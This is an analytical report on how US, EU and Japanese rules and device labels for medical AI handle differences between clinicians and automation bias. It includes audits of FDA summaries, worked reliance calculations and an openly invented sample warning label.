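The FDA reported that over several years it had put every application under one of the product codes on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance testing. Many of the applications came from companies with an earlier clearance. The FDA took this as evidence that past success doesn't guarantee good testing of the next product. Harrison.ai thought it suggested that the FDA's expectations should be reviewed. Either poor applications or unreasonable standards could explain the holds, so the statistic doesn't show which side is right.

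After the refusal, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* endorsed a suggestion from the public comments that standalone studies should replace reader studies as the main evidence. The company argues that reader studies are expensive and often unlike clinical practice, and that clinicians routinely check AI recommendations. The American College of Radiology suggested that, if the FDA granted the petition, evidence that a device improved readers' performance might matter less for devices that only qualified readers could use.

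Dropping reader studies would remove the main evidence about users before sale and put nothing better in its place. Harrison.ai is right that these studies are an imperfect guide to practice, but a standalone study gives no information about *r* or *w*. A qualification also doesn't guarantee that a clinician will respond well to the AI. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study all interpreted images professionally, and some still did worse with AI.

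The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. In its application, a company describes the changes it plans to make to a device, and it can then make them without applying again. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said it wouldn't solve the problem, because the plans are subject to the same evidence requirements.

### Proposals for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI imposes no requirements. According to its announcement, the FDA is considering a "competency assessment" for devices, loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic, then confirm in a clinical setting that it works as intended. The paper also covers monitoring after sale and systems that act with some independence. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Taylor reports that draft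 guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's priorities for the following year.

The comparison with doctors could be misleading if it means assessing only the device. A language model could pass a demanding examination and still make errors that are hard for a tired clinician to correct. The clinical stage could test for this if it included ordinary users and enough wrong answers to show how they responded.

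### Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider users' knowledge, experience, training and working environment when reducing the risk of mistakes in use. The AI Act, a general law on AI that the EU passed in 2024, adds more specific duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale.

Article 13 of the Act requires instructions for use to give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the information users need to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for particular groups of people. This means the people the hospital uses the system on, usually patients, and not the clinicians who operate it.

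Article 14 covers human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard or override it. The instructions must describe the measures that support this oversight.

A manufacturer could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a screen message, a training course or a design that makes checking easier. The Act doesn't limit how often users may follow a wrong output. Awareness alone may achieve little. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI critically, but errors deliberately inserted into ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores.

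Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly.

### AI in electronic health records

A different US rule covers AI that comes with a hospital's electronic record system. Since January 2025, developers who want federal certification for their record software have had to give users access to 31 standard items of information about the predictive AI they supply with it. These include the intended users, the AI's role in decisions, uses to avoid, how the developer tested the model and how well it performed.

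A hospital could use this information to check whether a sepsis model had worked on patients like its own. But none of the items covers how seeing the model's predictions changes clinicians' accuracy, or how much that change varies between clinicians. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

### The rules compared

The table lists what each rule or document contains on users, and whether it calls for the spread in assisted performance between them.

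| Rule or document | Legal force | Requirements or recommendations about users | Spread between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for prescription devices | Binding | Information that practitioners need for safe use | No |
| Colonoscopy detection software | Binding | Clinical and usability testing; warning about over-reliance | No |
| Radiology detection or diagnostic software | Binding | Evidence that readers improve; description of intended users and training | No |
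| Radiology triage software | Binding | Evidence of effective triage; description of intended users and training | No |
| Combined radiology software | Binding | Test readers who resemble intended users; evidence that they improve | Partly: results by user experience, if relevant |
| Image-taking guidance software | Binding | Performance in representative users; test of the training programme | No |
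| Skin-lesion devices | Binding since April 2026 | Better accuracy with the device than without; human factors assessment; risks of misinterpretation | Partly: precision of the device across operators |
| Draft guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | Draft in October 2026; not binding when final | Testing of clinicians together with the AI; over- and under-reliance | None mentioned by Henry and Forton |
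| Human factors guidance, May 2026 | Not binding | User-test results for some devices with critical tasks | None mentioned by Lenz |
| Decision support guidance, January 2026 | Not binding | Clinicians able to review the basis for advice | No |
| Generative AI discussion paper, August 2026 | None | Possible clinical confirmation before sale | None mentioned in the FDA's announcement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from August 2027 as passed; delay proposed | Instructions that support oversight; awareness of automation bias | No |
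| US health-record certification rule | Condition of certification from January 2025; removal proposed | Intended users and the AI's role in decisions | No |

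## What labels disclose and whether warnings change behaviour

Manufacturers can tell users more than the rules require. In the US, the easiest way to check whether they do is to read the summaries the FDA posts for devices it authorises. These summaries are separate from the label, and a hospital that buys a device also gets the full instructions for use, which may contain more. But a hospital still choosing between products may have little other information. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a review, notes that the summaries may lack information that some readers need.

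### Audits of public documents

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the documents for 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. They found that manufacturers had tested 56 of the devices (8%) with a human in the loop, meaning a person used the device during the test. Manufacturers had tested only 33 (5%) prospectively.

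The 8% figure probably makes detection and diagnostic software look worse than it is. The most common product codes in the review cover image processing, and a program that only measures an organ doesn't need a reader study as much as one that marks possible tumours.

User error rarely appears in the summaries either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices of all types that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. The summaries for 30 of them (4.3%) mentioned user errors, such as misinterpreting a result or giving the wrong dose. Nearly half of the summaries did not give a study design, and only 24% gave the device's sensitivity.

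The most recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), started with 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 that contained nothing relevant to any of its six criteria for trustworthy AI. Of the remaining 519, 136 (26%) had some evidence of usability, such as user testing, feedback from clinicians or a study of how the device fits into their work. Counting the 586 as having none would lower the share to about 12%.

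That share fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025. Over the same period, the share with evidence on fairness, usually a comparison of results between patient groups, rose from 12.8% to 33.5%. Manufacturers seem to be publishing more about differences between patients and less about the people who use the device. Lin and colleagues found a similar decline in a broader category. Manufacturers reported safety assessment results for 37% of devices authorised before 2021 and 13% of later ones.

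Even the summaries with usability evidence may include little about how clinicians respond to the AI. Salih and colleagues found that much of this evidence consisted of references to general standards, such as IEC 62366, which covers how to design and test a device for safe use. Compliance with such a standard has some value, but a hospital can't learn from it how often users accepted wrong outputs. The manufacturer may have measured this but described it only in its confidential application.

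Some products are much better documented than others. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documents for 14 products on questions about their purpose, development, testing and limits. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Vara, which made the software in the German screening study, had the highest score, and the products with no scientific publications had the lowest scores.

### Japanese labels

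In Japan, manufacturers publish a legally required label called the package insert. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products that the national regulator had approved by the end of 2024. Twelve inserts gave results for doctors working with the AI, from studies with 10 to 44 readers. The other eight reported only the AI's performance on its own, and five of those were for COVID-19 programs that the regulator had approved on condition that the makers study them further.

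Eleven of the 12 inserts split the results by the readers' specialty or experience, and the table gives four examples. The lung disease scores are AUCs, and the others are a similar measure that also accounts for whether the reader marked the right place.

| Product's task | Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrotic lung disease on chest X-rays | 5 specialists | 0.892 | 0.897 |
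| | 20 non-specialists | 0.788 | 0.831 |
| Rib fractures on CT | 5 specialists | 0.765 | 0.821 |
| | 5 residents | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Abnormal shadows on chest X-rays | 3 radiologists | 0.713 | 0.772 |
| | 7 non-specialists | 0.714 | 0.771 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 6 specialists | 0.625 | 0.743 |
| | 6 junior doctors | 0.584 | 0.771 |
| | 6 technologists | 0.683 | 0.804 |

A hospital whose lung specialists read all its chest X-rays could learn from these figures that the first product made almost no difference to people like them. The rib fracture software helped specialists more than residents, at least among the ten readers tested, so AI doesn't always help beginners most. In groups this small, one unusual reader can change the result, and none of the inserts gave results for individual readers.

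### What four US summaries contain

Saige-Dx, made by DeepHealth, marks and scores suspicious areas on three-dimensional mammograms. According to the summary of its first FDA clearance in 2022 (copy hosted by Innolitics, a consulting firm), 18 radiologists read 240 cases, 100 of them cancers, with and without the software. Their average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.925 with it. Breast specialists went from 0.885 to 0.931 and generalists from 0.826 to 0.911, so the gap shrank from 0.059 to 0.020. DeepHealth also reported that all 18 improved but didn't give the smallest gain, which could have been close to zero.

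Summaries for later versions contain less information about users. According to Innolitics, the summary for version 3.1.0 states that all tests met their criteria but gives neither the criteria nor the results. In June the FDA (2026) cleared a version that compares each mammogram with the patient's earlier ones. This version removes some false boxes and highlights boxes that match an earlier finding.

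DeepHealth tested this version only on its own, without radiologists. The new summary still includes the claim that Saige-Dx "can help improve reader performance", but has no reader results to support it. It reports that the software performed similarly across breast densities, ages, ethnic groups and scanner makers. Radiologists might trust a highlighted box more than an ordinary one, and a standalone test can't show whether they do.

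In March the FDA (2026) cleared version 1.2 of Lunit INSIGHT DBT, which does a similar job. Its summary compares the AI alone with 15 radiologists working without it. On 258 cases, the AI had an AUC of 0.943 and the radiologists averaged 0.898. The summary contains no results for radiologists using the software. A radiologist who reads it learns that the AI did better than the average radiologist, and that it does not replace their own judgement. It is hard to act on both messages together, and the first may well be easier to remember.

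Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* describes a third mammography program. With it, 23 radiologists raised their AUC by 0.074 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.047 to 0.101. The interval also puts a rough ceiling on how much the radiologists' true gains differed. If the average gain over *n* readers has a standard error of *s*, then

standard deviation of true gains ≤ about s·√n

because differences between readers are only one source of uncertainty about the average. Here *s* is about 0.014 and the ceiling is about 0.066. If gains followed a normal distribution with that spread, about 13% of radiologists would do worse with the software. The real figure is probably lower, since some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of cases. But the published result fits both a program that helps everyone about equally and one that makes an eighth of its users worse, and few buyers are likely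 to do the calculation.

The fourth product is for doctors who are not dermatologists. Innolitics' *DermaSensor* reproduces the FDA's 2024 decision on a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious skin lesion and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". Innolitics also lists the special controls, which required evidence that doctors diagnose lesions more accurately with the device than without it. That requirement probably explains why the summary includes more about users than the two 2026 summaries. Primary care doctors' sensitivity for skin cancer was 91.4% with the device and 82.0% without it. In a second study, of pigmented lesions, it was 86.3% with the device and 80.5% without it.

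The manufacturer showed only that doctors' AUC was not meaningfully worse with the device, so some of the gain in sensitivity may have come from referring more patients overall, including healthy ones.

### Whether clinicians can use the figures

Kikuchi and colleagues describe the package insert as a clinician's first point of reference, but they studied the documents and didn't check whether anyone reads them. Clinicians who do read them might not understand them. Health Education England, formerly the training body for England's health service, interviewed people about what gives clinicians confidence in AI. Interviewees thought most healthcare workers don't know enough to ask meaningful questions about features such as an AI's stated certainty. This was their impression of colleagues, and the interviews did not test anyone's understanding of a label.

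In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), Shick, Webber and colleagues at the FDA discuss what transparency should mean for these devices. They think few products come with information about the algorithm that consumers can understand, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*.

Even a clear figure can take some work to apply. DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% in its main trial. If a doctor used it on 1,000 suspicious lesions, 100 of which were cancer, it would display "Investigate Further" for about 809, and only about one in eight of those would be cancer. It would display "Monitor" for the other 191, of which four or five would be cancer. "Monitor" is therefore much more informative than "Investigate Further", but a doctor who remembered only the 95.5% would probably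 not guess this.

The figures can also depend on a setting that the reader of the label didn't choose. Lunit's new version lets users choose among three thresholds for flagging a mammogram. The table applies the results for the default and strictest settings to 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer.

| | Default setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.1% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 77.6% | 93.4% |
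| Women with cancer flagged | 46 | 41 |
| Healthy women flagged | 2,227 | 653 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 17 |

Radiologists at two hospitals could have the same software and instructions, yet one group could see more than three times as many flags as the other because the hospitals use different settings. Given what each group saw, it would be reasonable for them to trust the flags to different degrees. The accuracy figures in the label are little help to a radiologist who doesn't know which setting the hospital uses.

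Health Education England also describes confusion about what information an AI's output already takes into account. For example, an AI may classify a lesion as harmless in a patient with strong risk factors for skin cancer. Those risk factors are a good reason to refer the patient anyway if the AI used only the photograph, but a weaker reason if it used them too. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. A plain list of the AI's inputs could help if doctors remember it when seeing patients.

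### What a warning has to achieve

The warning for Saige-Dx has not changed since 2022. It describes the software as an "adjunct tool" that does not replace the physician's own review, and states that decisions "should not be made solely based on analysis by Saige-Dx." It does not explain what a radiologist should do differently when reading a mammogram.

Some of DermaSensor's limitations are much easier to follow. Doctors should not use it on tattoos, on the palms or within 1 cm of the eye. For patients with darker skin, for whom there is less evidence on melanoma, they should base the decision to refer a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on their own concern. Each limitation specifies a situation and what to do in it. A warning about over-reliance is harder to write this way, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

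A warning that makes users more sceptical can also do harm. In the equation for assisted accuracy, suppose a warning raises *w*, the chance of a right decision when the output is wrong, by Δw, and lowers *r*, the chance when the output is right, by Δr. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − a)·Δw > a·Δr

If the AI is right 90% of the time, *w* has to rise by more than nine points for every point that *r* falls. If the AI is right 70% of the time, *w* has to rise by only a little over two points.

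Suppose a warning raises *w* from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers *r* from 0.98 to 0.93 for Clinician A, who accepts nearly everything in the earlier example. That increase in *w* would be an impressive result.

| Share of outputs that are right | Accuracy before the warning | Accuracy after the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 87.7% | −2.5 points |
| 70% | 74.6% | 77.1% | +2.5 points |
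| 50% | 59.0% | 66.5% | +7.5 points |

The bottom row matters for interpreting experiments because researchers often make half of the AI's outputs wrong. A warning could look very successful in such a study and still make clinicians less accurate with a good device.

The calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is too simple for screening. In the screening clinic described earlier, the device flagged 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. If a warning led clinicians to dismiss an extra tenth of all flags, they would avoid about ten false alarms and miss about one more case. Whether this is an improvement depends on the disease.

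Health Education England's interviewees expected junior staff to accept AI predictions too readily, while specialists tended to be sceptical already. The same warning could therefore help junior staff but lead specialists to under-rely on AI even more.

There is some evidence that written instructions have limited effect. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them. That instruction was meant to increase reliance on the AI, whereas a typical warning is meant to reduce it, but in both cases radiologists weigh written guidance against what they see on the screen.

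Drug warnings are loosely analogous to warnings on AI device labels. Alerts in prescribing software appear while the clinician is deciding and name the drug concerned, yet clinicians in the kidney studies cited earlier often disregarded such systems. A general caution in a manual last opened months ago has neither advantage. But clinicians see far more drug alerts than AI manuals, which may be part of the reason they ignore the alerts.

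### Confidence displays and explanations

A confidence display can warn about a particular output instead of the device in general. In an encouraging trial by Qazi and colleagues, showing accuracy ratings for ChatGPT's recommendations led to an overall gain of 7.6 points. Half of the recommendations contained errors, so if the ratings made no difference in the error-free cases, the gain in the cases with errors would be about 15 points.

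However, the overall gain is almost the same as in the bottom row of the table above, where *r* fell as *w* rose. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether the doctors became better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. To predict the display's effect with a more accurate model, one would need separate results for the sound and faulty recommendations.

Any confidence figure that a device displays must also be accurate. Health Education England notes that poor calibration is common in AI, especially in deep neural networks, and gives the example of a system that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A doctor who trusted the 80% figure would check the system's outputs too little. The organisation recommends that developers demonstrate good calibration before anyone uses such figures to decide how far to trust an output.

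Its interviewees disagreed about whether clinicians want this information. Some always valued more context, while others preferred a definite answer and wanted the AI to give no opinion when it was too uncertain. Clinicians who are short of time or working at the edge of their expertise are the most important to warn, but they may prefer the definite answer.

Explanations seem less promising as a warning. They did not reduce the harm from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and car buyers who were shown the assessments behind the AI's advice overrode wrong advice less often. Health Education England describes one likely reason. A program that detects collapsed lungs may highlight much the same areas on most patients' X-rays, whether or not the lung has collapsed. Clinicians can see from the highlighting that the program generally relies on sensible areas, but not whether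 it is wrong about this patient.

### Training with the AI's mistakes

Training can show clinicians what an AI's mistakes look like. Before the experiment in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI's vendor gave 22 mammogram readers a 10-minute video and 100 practice cases. Each case came with the AI's decision, the true answer and the location of any cancer. All but one of the readers were new to AI. The vendor designed the training to resemble what a clinic would get.

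This format is sensible, but all the readers had the training, so nobody can tell how much it helped. The number of mistakes in the practice set also matters. If the AI was right in 90 of the 100 cases, each reader saw ten mistakes, perhaps including only a few missed cancers. A trainer could add more mistakes, but readers might then think the software is worse than it is.

Examples may also make people trust the AI more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* first showed readers five cases that the AI had marked correctly, to build their trust in it. The inexperienced readers then followed many of its false marks. The study had no comparison group that skipped the examples, so their effect is unknown, but a sales demonstration that shows only successes could plausibly build trust in the same way.

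General teaching about AI seems to be weaker protection. In the Pakistani trial, the planted errors misled doctors who had taken a course on AI, though they might have done worse without it. The review of 140 papers cited earlier was more favourable to training on the specific tool.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to show clinicians the AI's output only after they have formed their own opinion. Some manufacturers have written this into their devices' instructions. Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* describes a 2013 mammography program and says radiologists should review its marks only after an initial read. Innolitics describes a similar condition for Samsung's lung nodule software. In contrast, Saige-Dx and Lunit INSIGHT DBT are for use while the radiologist reads the image.

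An instruction to read a scan before turning on the AI's marks depends on the user's patience. A radiologist with a long list of scans can turn the marks on straight away, and the final report will not show it. Software can enforce the order instead. In the German screening study, the safety-net alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal, so it could not discourage the first search for cancer.

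The disadvantage is that people may defend a decision they have already made. German radiologists rejected about half of the safety-net alerts, and rejecting any that were correct would count as under-reliance. But the study had no group that saw the same alerts before reading, so we can't tell whether the order made a difference.

The aneurysm experiment used the opposite order, with readers examining the AI's marks before the original images. The task, the software and the readers also differed from those in the German study, so comparing the two can't show whether the order caused the inexperienced readers' mistakes. A fair test would give similar clinicians the same outputs in both orders and record *r* and *w* separately, since deciding before seeing the AI's output could easily lower one while raising the other.

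### Why engineers put written warnings last

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on written safety information and training only for the risks that remain. The reasoning is that a safer design works for every user, including one who is tired or has never opened the manual. DeepHealth lists ISO 14971 among the standards it followed for Saige-Dx.

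The new Saige-Dx uses earlier mammograms to remove false boxes, which is a change to the design. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for PowerLook Tomo Detection, another mammography program, describes an older example. The maker limited the software to five marks per image set because radiologists who tried a prototype felt that more could be distracting. The limit works without radiologists having to remember a warning about distraction, but the software might leave out a sixth mark that was the only correct one.

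Protective measures include alerts for unusual cases. Health Education England gives the example of a lung cancer program whose training data included nobody with part of a lung removed. When such a patient has an X-ray, the program can detect that the image is unlike its training data and warn the radiologist that the result is less reliable. A label could contain the same information, but the radiologist would have to remember it months later, when such a patient came in. The alert would still have to be fairly accurate, or radiologists would learn to ignore it.

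Design changes can also increase reliance. Lunit's new version has an optional feature that automatically fills in a report from the AI's rating of the case. It saves typing, but a radiologist who disagrees has to delete a conclusion they would not have written. Lunit states that its new features raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The summary reports no test of whether radiologists accept more wrong ratings when the report is already written.

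### Readers who never use the device

The objections to written warnings mostly concern the clinician at the screen, but labels have other readers who may be easier to influence. A head of radiology choosing a product has time to compare figures and makes one decision for the whole department. A hospital staffed mainly by generalists might buy Saige-Dx because of the 2022 results for generalists. Someone setting up Lunit's software could use the published sensitivity and specificity to choose a threshold. If a trainer knew that users often missed a certain kind of cancer when the AI failed to mark it, they could collect examples for new staff.

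None of these people needs to resist automation bias on a particular case, so experiments on warnings don't measure how useful a label is to them. But they do need the relevant results, and a buyer who compared the 2026 summaries for Saige-Dx and Lunit would find no figures for radiologists using either version.

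## Proposals for a label that warns of differences between users

Researchers have proposed several standard labels for medical AI, mostly modelled on those for drugs and packaged food. Any of them would help hospitals compare products. But they mostly describe the algorithm and its data, and only one of the main designs mentions differences between users.

### Published designs

The Model Facts label grew out of a model that estimates, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model's developers at Duke University wanted to find patients who might need palliative care. During planning, someone asked whether doctors could also use the model to choose patients for intensive care. That could be dangerous, because some groups of patients have a low death rate only because they usually get intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes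 an early one-page fact sheet with a warning against this use.

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020), Sendak, Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a general label design, using a sepsis model as the example. The one-page label gives the model's name, version and location, how it calculates risk, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. For instance, it warns against using the sepsis model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. These warnings are specific enough to follow, but the label has no section on whether clinicians make better decisions with the model, or on how much clinicians differ.

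Sendak and colleagues want each hospital that adopts a model to produce a new label with local performance figures. A hospital could add results for its own clinicians, although Sendak and colleagues don't propose this.

*"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) lists eleven types of information for a one-page label. Two of them concern users. The label should name the intended users and any training they need, and for some devices it should warn that "variance may increase through human factors". Gerke took this point from the 2020 paper on the "system" view, which she co-wrote. Of these designs, hers comes closest to warning of differences between users, but the warning is one sentence in a long article. She doesn't specify which devices need it, and a radiologist reading it would not know what to do differently.

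Gerke also suggests that software should display the label when it opens, and that manufacturers should show that people can understand the device from the label alone. The FDA required a similar test for Apple's ECG app. Such a test would measure whether clinicians understand a human-factors warning, but not whether they act on it.

Her later proposal, *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (2025), renames the one-page design an "AI Facts label" and adds a simpler label like those on the front of food packets. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *FDA needs to develop labeling standards for AI-powered medical devices*, the proposal includes separate AI Facts labels for practitioners and consumers, a phone app, and extras such as a "trustworthy AI" symbol. If a device earned the symbol for having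 diverse training data, clinicians might also trust its individual outputs more, including incorrect ones.

In 2024, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed "responsible use" labels based on those for prescription drugs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says that a label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. "Manner" is the part that concerns users. For example, if a developer had tested a generative model only for suggesting billing codes from a patient's notes, the label would list that as an approved use and warn staff not to use the model to decide who sees a specialist. Such a label would cover what people use a model for, but not how they respond to its outputs when they use it as intended.

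Other templates contain even less about users. The one in *Striking a Balance* covers the algorithm, the evidence, the training data, bias and performance.

### Which devices need a warning

If every AI device carried a human-factors warning, clinicians would soon stop noticing it. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, similarly recommends concentrating monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could do real harm, because hospitals won't adopt a monitoring system that costs too much or takes too much staff time.

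The evidence in the earlier sections suggests a test for choosing the devices. A device needs a warning if a clinician's decision stands between its output and harm to a patient, and at least one of these is true:

- Wrong outputs are hard to notice. The best sign is that clinicians do clearly worse on the AI's mistakes than on the same cases without AI.
- Results differ widely between users. One possible threshold is a best estimate that more than one user in ten does worse with the device than without it.
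- The intended users, or the way they will work, differ from those in the manufacturer's tests.

The one-in-ten threshold is a judgement, and a regulator might prefer another. If gains are normally distributed, a device crosses it when their standard deviation exceeds about 0.8 times the average gain. The gains from a device that helps a lot on average can therefore vary quite widely without requiring a warning.

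A manufacturer could avoid the second condition by never measuring the spread, so the label should at least state when nobody has measured it. The third condition can also be hard to apply. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that many products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. If the statement omits who should use the device, it would be sensible to assume that some users will differ from those tested. That difference can matter for experts as well as beginners. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* reports that AI helps less experienced operators most, while it adds little for experts and occasionally adds "noise", so results from beginners could mislead a specialist clinic.

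An autonomous eye-screening device doesn't need this warning, because no clinician reviews its reading of the photographs. It would be more useful for the label to tell users that nobody supervises the device's decisions, as Gerke proposes for autonomous devices. Staff still take the photographs, so the label could also state what training they need and how the share of unusable photographs varied between operators.

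A mammography aid needs the warning. It meets the test because the radiologist makes the decision and the Nottingham experiment suggests that the software's misses are hard to notice. There is also some evidence of wide differences between users. In the 2003 experiment, for example, recalls rose much more for some users than for others.

An LLM that advises on diagnosis needs a warning too. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation can hide the model's uncertainty and makes clinicians less likely to work out an alternative. The Pakistani trial with altered ChatGPT advice supports this. Doctors also write their own questions, so two of them may get different advice about the same patient.

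Useful numbers would be much harder to put in the LLM's warning. A manufacturer could test family doctors who use the LLM to diagnose chest pain, but the results might not apply to surgeons who use it to check prescriptions. The label would need to tie each figure to a particular task, much as Ghassemi and Nsoesie tie approval to particular uses. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined medical task or users, and no FDA-regulated label to put a warning on.

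### A sample warning

The warning below is for an invented mammography program called ExampleMark, which marks suspicious areas. All the figures are invented too.

| Part of the warning | Text |
|---|---|
| What to do | If you see something suspicious that ExampleMark has not marked, follow it up as you would without the software. |
| Average results | Radiologists found 87% of cancers with ExampleMark and 84% without it. They recalled 7% of healthy women with it and 9% without it. |
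| Differences between users | About four in five radiologists like those we tested would find between 82% and 92% of cancers with ExampleMark. We estimate that one in eight would find fewer cancers with it than without it, but the true share could be anywhere from almost none to one in four. |
| When ExampleMark was right | Radiologists found 92% of the cancers it marked. They found 86% of the same cancers without it. |
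| When ExampleMark was wrong | Radiologists found 45% of the cancers it failed to mark. They found 65% of the same cancers without it. |
| Who took part and how | Forty qualified radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without ExampleMark, at least four weeks apart. They searched each image before turning on the marks. No patient's care depended on their answers. |
| Training they had | One hour, including 30 of ExampleMark's real mistakes. |
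| What we did not test | Trainees; reading with the marks already on; busy shifts; use for more than a month; versions after 2.0. |

The first row gives a situation and an action because a general caution may have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable. The row about correct marks is included because a radiologist who read only about mistakes might dismiss too many correct marks. Nobody knows whether this wording would work, but the manufacturer could test it by giving it to half of the readers in a study and comparing how the two halves respond to right and wrong outputs.

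Showing all eight rows of the label on screen could clutter it. The clinician using the software needs only the first row, and perhaps the one about missed cancers, while buyers and trainers can read the rest in the instructions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* suggests that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support may reflect a shift towards avoiding information overload. Participants in the interview study *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information to be available within the software at all times, in statistical terms that clinicians know instead of developers' jargon, and warned that clinicians might otherwise ignore it.

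A warning like this could also shift blame onto clinicians. If a radiologist drops a suspicion because ExampleMark has not marked it, and the woman has cancer, the manufacturer can point to the first row. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. However, Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that clear labelling will help to protect doctors from liability.

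The row about missed cancers might help the radiologist's case by showing that the manufacturer knew trained radiologists would make this mistake more often with the software, which would make it harder to blame the mistake on one person's carelessness. A vague reminder that the software doesn't replace clinical judgement provides no such evidence. Gerke also argues that a label must never be an excuse for selling a poorly designed device. It is uncertain how a court would weigh all this, and manufacturers might resist publishing the figure because it could shift blame from clinicians to them.

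### How a reader study produces the figures

The invented study used real mistakes by the software and included far more of them than a clinic would see.

| Type of case | Cases in the study | Right decisions with ExampleMark | Right decisions without it | Frequency in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked | 100 | 92% | 86% | 90% of cancers |
| Cancer, not marked | 50 | 45% | 65% | 10% of cancers |
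| Healthy, no mark | 100 | 96% | 93% | 90% of healthy women |
| Healthy, wrongly marked | 50 | 70% | 74% | 10% of healthy women |

The last column comes from running the software alone on a large, ordinary group of patients. The manufacturer uses it to weight the results:

sensitivity with ExampleMark = 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 45% ≈ 87%

sensitivity without it = 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 65% ≈ 84%

Without weighting, a helpful device would look harmful, because readers found 76% of the study's 150 cancers with the software and 79% without it. The recall figures come from the same calculation for healthy women.

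To find the range across users, the manufacturer calculates each radiologist's weighted sensitivity. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. With this number of cases, chance alone would produce about 2.5 points. Subtracting the chance part, as Yu and colleagues did, gives

true standard deviation = √(4.7² − 2.5²) ≈ 4.0 points

If radiologists' true scores follow a normal distribution, the middle 80% are within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, or about 5 points either way. That gives the range of 82% to 92%.

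The share of radiologists who do worse can be estimated from their individual gains. The average gain is 3.4 points. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and chance alone would produce one of 4.1, the true standard deviation is about 3.0. About 13% of radiologists would then have a true gain below zero, so ExampleMark would need a warning under the second condition of the test as well as the first.

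### How many users a stable range needs

The table shows how precisely studies of different sizes could estimate the true spread in radiologists' sensitivity with ExampleMark, if each radiologist read the same number of cases.

| Radiologists in the study | 95% range for the true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 to 6.4 |
| 40 | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 to 4.9 |

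With data from 10 radiologists, the true spread could be half or double the best estimate. Forty radiologists seems a reasonable minimum for a rough range. A label that gave separate ranges for specialists and generalists would need about 40 of each. The two real mammography programs described earlier with published results for assisted readers had 18 and 23 readers.

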